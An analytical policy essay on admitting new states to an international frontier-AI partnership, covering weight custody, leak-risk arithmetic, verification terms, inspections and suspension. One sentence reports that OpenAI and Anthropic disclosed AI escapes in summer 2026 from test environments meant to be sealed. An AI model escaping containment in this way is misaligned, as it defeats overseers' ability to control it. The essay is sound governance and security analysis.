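Under central custody, the weights never leave a few jointly guarded sites, and members use the model remotely or send staff to work there. Reviewers would then focus less on the candidate's data centres and more on the people it sends. If every member receives a copy, a thief needs to steal only one, so reviewers would have to examine every national system that could hold the weights.

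*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies and describes two ways to share a model within it. The partnership could hold the weights centrally and give members access to the model, which lowers the risk of theft. If the systems were secure enough, it could instead send the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each country. Governments may want the weights themselves, and running the model in several countries could be faster and more efficient.

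Proposals that start from the dangers of advanced AI tend to call for central custody. Hausenloy and colleagues would accept a network of fewer than ten coordinated labs instead of MAGIC's single facility, but concede this would make security and control harder. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues) would likewise confine very high-risk AI to an international joint lab.

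Forethought's plan to split the encrypted weights among the founders is an intermediate option. The machines still have to decrypt the weights to run the model, so reviewers would concentrate on the places where that happens. Abecassis and colleagues let the founders of their partnership choose whether to license the models, run them centrally or release them openly, and assume licensing as an illustration. Open release would make most checks on a member's weight security pointless, because anyone could download the weights.

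Even under central custody, a member with remote access can train an imitation on the model's answers. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a flaw at OpenAI that could have made such copying cheaper.

### How each new member adds to the risk

Suppose ten members hold copies, and each has a 3% chance of leaking the weights in a given year. If the chances are independent, the chance of at least one leak is

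1 − 0.97^10 ≈ 26%

An eleventh member with a 10% chance raises this to

1 − 0.97^10 × 0.90 ≈ 34%

Nobody has measured these chances for real states, but small risks add up quickly. At 26% a year, the chance of a leak within three years is 60%. The current members' security matters as much as the candidate's. If each of the ten members cut its yearly chance of a leak from 3% to 2%, they could admit the candidate and the group's yearly risk would stay at about 26%.

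Central custody removes the newcomer's buildings from this calculation, but not its people. Suppose each of the ten members sends ten researchers to the joint sites, and each researcher has a 0.1% chance per year of leaking the weights. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then about 10%. If the newcomer's vetting is poor and each of its ten researchers has a 1% chance, that chance rises to about 18%, so those ten would add almost as much risk as the hundred already there.

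The members' chances of a leak are unlikely to be independent, because members will probably use the same chips and much of the same software, so one flaw could expose them all. Suppose that in any year there is a 2% chance of a shared flaw that makes all ten members leak, and that other causes bring each member's total to 3%. The chance of at least one leak is then about 12%, compared with 26% if the chances were independent, because many of the leaks would happen together. Ten leaks of the same file do little more harm than one. But reviewers who examine one state at a time can easily overlook a shared flaw, and the true risk is then higher than they estimate.

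AI companies have already had similar failures close together. *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, 2026) points out that in the escapes OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026, both companies had run cybersecurity tests in environments that were supposed to be sealed.

A break-in at the newcomer can also spread to the other members. If access through the newcomer's network raises each old member's yearly chance of a break-in from 3% to 4%, the total yearly chance is 40% instead of 34%.

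Attackers also choose their targets. Suppose the whole danger comes from one intelligence service, which makes one serious attempt a year against the weakest member. With ten members at 3%, the service has a 3% chance of success. When the eleventh joins, the service attacks that member instead and has a 10% chance. Admission then more than triples the risk, whereas it raised the risk by less than a third when the members' risks were assumed to be independent.

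### Six terms and what they can verify

The members could attach six kinds of condition to admission. Most make some claim easier to check, but none removes the need for trust.

| Term | Claim that reviewers could now check | New grade | What they would still take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access in stages | Staff follow the rules for restricted material | Observed | Equal care with a more valuable model |
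| Trial period with monitoring equipment | Declared data centres do only declared work | Observed during the trial | No hidden site, and the same conduct afterwards |
| Expiry of ratings | Defences still stop current attackers | Tested | No theft between tests |
| Inspections at short notice | Ordinary days are like the days of the review | Observed | No quick act between visits |
| Duties to report | Incidents reach the members promptly | Tested, by drills | No incidents that the government hides |
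| Suspension of access | None | Unchanged | Every claim that was on trust before |

The candidate could gain access in stages, first using a model remotely, then sending researchers to a joint site, then storing the weights of an outdated model, and finally receiving the weights of current models. The members should tie each stage to a specific finding, such as a test showing that no administrator acting alone can copy the weights out. The candidate would then know what to fix, and a member that wanted to delay the candidate's progress would have to dispute that finding.

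The United States eased its ban on foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 in stages in June 2026. According to Fortune (2026), the Commerce Department first allowed release to "certain trusted partners". A government can draw up a list of partners quickly, but a country left off the list may not learn what it has to improve.

Staged access works well against a careless state but poorly against a patient one, which has every reason to guard the old model perfectly while it waits for the newest. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey suggest growing the partnership in stages too, starting with a few countries and adding more as its institutions and working routines mature.

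Members could run their power meters, network taps and cameras in the candidate's declared data centres for a one-year trial. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around such devices until research improves them, so the trial would test the equipment as well as the candidate. American and Soviet scientists ran a similar trial in 1988, when they measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare their methods. A treaty limiting the size of such tests came into force two years later.

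The candidate could also store records of what its models processed and give the reviewers only a cryptographic fingerprint of each record. The reviewers would pick fingerprints at random and ask for the matching records. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing such data costs around 0.01% as much as processing it with a large model, so expense would be a weak reason for the candidate to refuse.

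A year without a known leak is weak evidence that a state is secure. A state with a 10% yearly chance of a leak would still avoid one 90% of the time, compared with 97% for a state with a 3% chance. The meters and records are much more informative.

Ratings should expire because attackers improve so quickly that an old test result means little. Expiry is also politically useful, because a member that doubts an ally's defences does not have to propose reducing the ally's access. Access drops to the previous stage unless the ally passes a new test. Ratings for walls could last for years and those for software only months. The appointment of a new head of security could end a rating early.

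**Inspections at short notice.** Before admission, a candidate may refuse a short-notice inspection without breaking any rule. The terms of admission can change this. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could define refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. Visits are more likely to catch violations that last longer. If the candidate moves chips out of a hall for 30 days, four visits on random days of the year have a 29% chance of catching it, and twelve have a 64% chance. Copying the weights over a fast internal link takes only minutes, so no realistic number of visits would catch it.

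**Duties to report** can cover planned work as well as incidents. The draft treaty that MIRI summarises would make developers report the code, data and estimated number of operations for any training run above a set size. The treaty's staff could read the data under supervision at the secure site, and American and Chinese inspectors there would both have to approve the run. In a joint lab, reviewers could check a reported run against the meter readings, but they would have no similar check on a theft that the government had decided to conceal.

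**Suspension of access.** The threat of suspension gives a member a reason to comply, but doesn't show whether it does. Suspension works best under central custody, where members can use a model without holding its weights. According to Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, the American ban of June 2026 cut off European organisations, including the EU's cybersecurity agency, only ten days after they gained access to Mythos 5. They had never held the weights, so there were no copies to recover.

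Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey present this story as a warning against depending on a foreign government, and a candidate might draw the same lesson about the joint lab. Abecassis and colleagues offer guaranteed access as one of the main reasons to join. They also expect members' differing interests to make it hard to withhold a model from everyone, which would protect small members but could delay action against a guilty one. The terms could protect small members and still allow prompt action by listing the grounds for suspension, limiting a first suspension to, say, 30 days, and requiring a vote to extend it.

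Forethought's proposal would also give every founding member's leader access to kill switches for the project's data centres. If any leader could use a switch alone, one government could shut down the lab over an unrelated dispute.

### Ambiguous findings

Many findings will fit both an innocent explanation and a guilty one. If reviewers return to a declared data centre and find broken seals on two racks, a technician may have replaced a faulty cable, or someone may have removed chips. Baker and colleagues list five responses for such cases, in order of severity.

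1. Ask for an explanation. Arms control treaties have used standing commissions of experts for this, so that a misunderstanding doesn't become a diplomatic dispute.
2. Investigate the doubtful area more closely, for instance by counting every chip in the hall. The IAEA does something similar when it takes a nuclear facility's inventory again. The trouble and expense also encourage the host to keep better records.
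3. Use more intrusive methods than the rules normally allow. A test that usually gives only a yes or no could reveal more detail, and as a last resort outsiders could read the code.
4. Demand that some or all of the computers stop while the investigation continues.
5. Impose part of a penalty, or a penalty with some probability, so that a state can't get away with a large violation by dividing it into several doubtful ones.

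Before admission, the members can use the first three if the candidate agrees, but they have little power to impose the last two. The closest alternative they have is to admit the candidate at a lower stage.

Reviewers should also consider ambiguous findings together. If each of ten findings has an 80% chance of being innocent, and the chances are independent, the chance that all ten are innocent is only about 11%. But one ordinary cause, such as a careless records office, could explain all ten, so reviewers should look for a common cause before combining the probabilities this way.

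At some point the members have to decide despite the doubt. They can make two mistakes, admitting an unsound candidate or refusing a sound one, and admission makes sense if

chance that it is unsound < cost of wrongly refusing ÷ (cost of wrongly refusing + cost of wrongly admitting)

Suppose wrongly admitting a state to full membership, with its own copy of the weights, would do nine times as much harm as wrongly refusing one. The members should then admit a state only if the chance that it is unsound is below 10%. In the earlier illustration, a candidate with a clean report still had a 15% chance of a serious hidden weakness, so it would be refused full membership. If it received only remote access, wrongly admitting it might do just twice as much harm as wrongly refusing it. The limit would then be about 33%, and the same candidate would be admitted.

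Members will probably underestimate how much they lose by refusing a candidate, because the press reports leaks but not the contributions a rejected state would have made. The lab would go without the candidate's money, electricity and researchers. The rejected state might also join a rival project or build its own, and the members would lose their best chance to inspect its data centres.

The candidate should bear the burden of proof for anything it can show, such as its locks, logs, laws and chips, because it holds the evidence. It can't prove that no spy has infiltrated it or that it has no hidden data centre. If the members demanded such proof, they would have to refuse every applicant, and they couldn't meet the standard themselves. For those claims, the candidate should let the reviewers search and should respond to any specific evidence against it. A member that still objects should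 have to produce such evidence.

After admission, the burden of proof should depend on what the members want to do. Reasonable suspicion could justify a pause of a few days, because waiting for proof might give a thief time to finish. Expulsion should require much stronger evidence, unless the accused state refuses to let anyone investigate.

### What suspension cannot undo

On the day of a suspension, the lab can close accounts, send staff home and stop delivering new models, but it can't retrieve a copy of the weights that the member already has. Reviewers could watch officials wipe every declared drive, but they would have to trust that no other copy exists.

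A suspended member also needs chips to use its copy, and chips are easier to track. Baker and colleagues find that they take up a lot of space, while datasets and algorithms take up very little. The other members could therefore stop supplying it with new chips and wait for the stolen model to become outdated. That would be harder under the US-led partnership described earlier, which might sell or transfer its chips to licensed organisations in member states after training a model. A suspended member could then have both the weights and the chips to run them. If the lab leased the chips instead, it would at least keep a legal claim to them.

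The lab has even less control over methods. Abecassis and colleagues observe that AI developers rely mainly on trade secrets, because patenting a technique would reveal how it works. Unlike a patent, a trade secret gives little protection against a former partner who already knows it. The partnership they describe would also share research findings regularly, so a state could learn a great deal in its first year.

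Hausenloy and colleagues would bind MAGIC's scientists with non-disclosure agreements, backed by the threat of prison, and bar them from doing similar work after they leave. These rules could deter a researcher who stays in a country that enforces them. But a researcher who returned to a suspended state would answer to its courts, which might be unwilling to punish someone for helping that state.

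Before each new stage, the members should therefore assume that the candidate will keep whatever they give it. They might accept that for outputs from a model they host, or for weights that are two years out of date. Before sharing the newest weights or unpublished training methods, they would need to trust the state with them even if it left the lab the following year.
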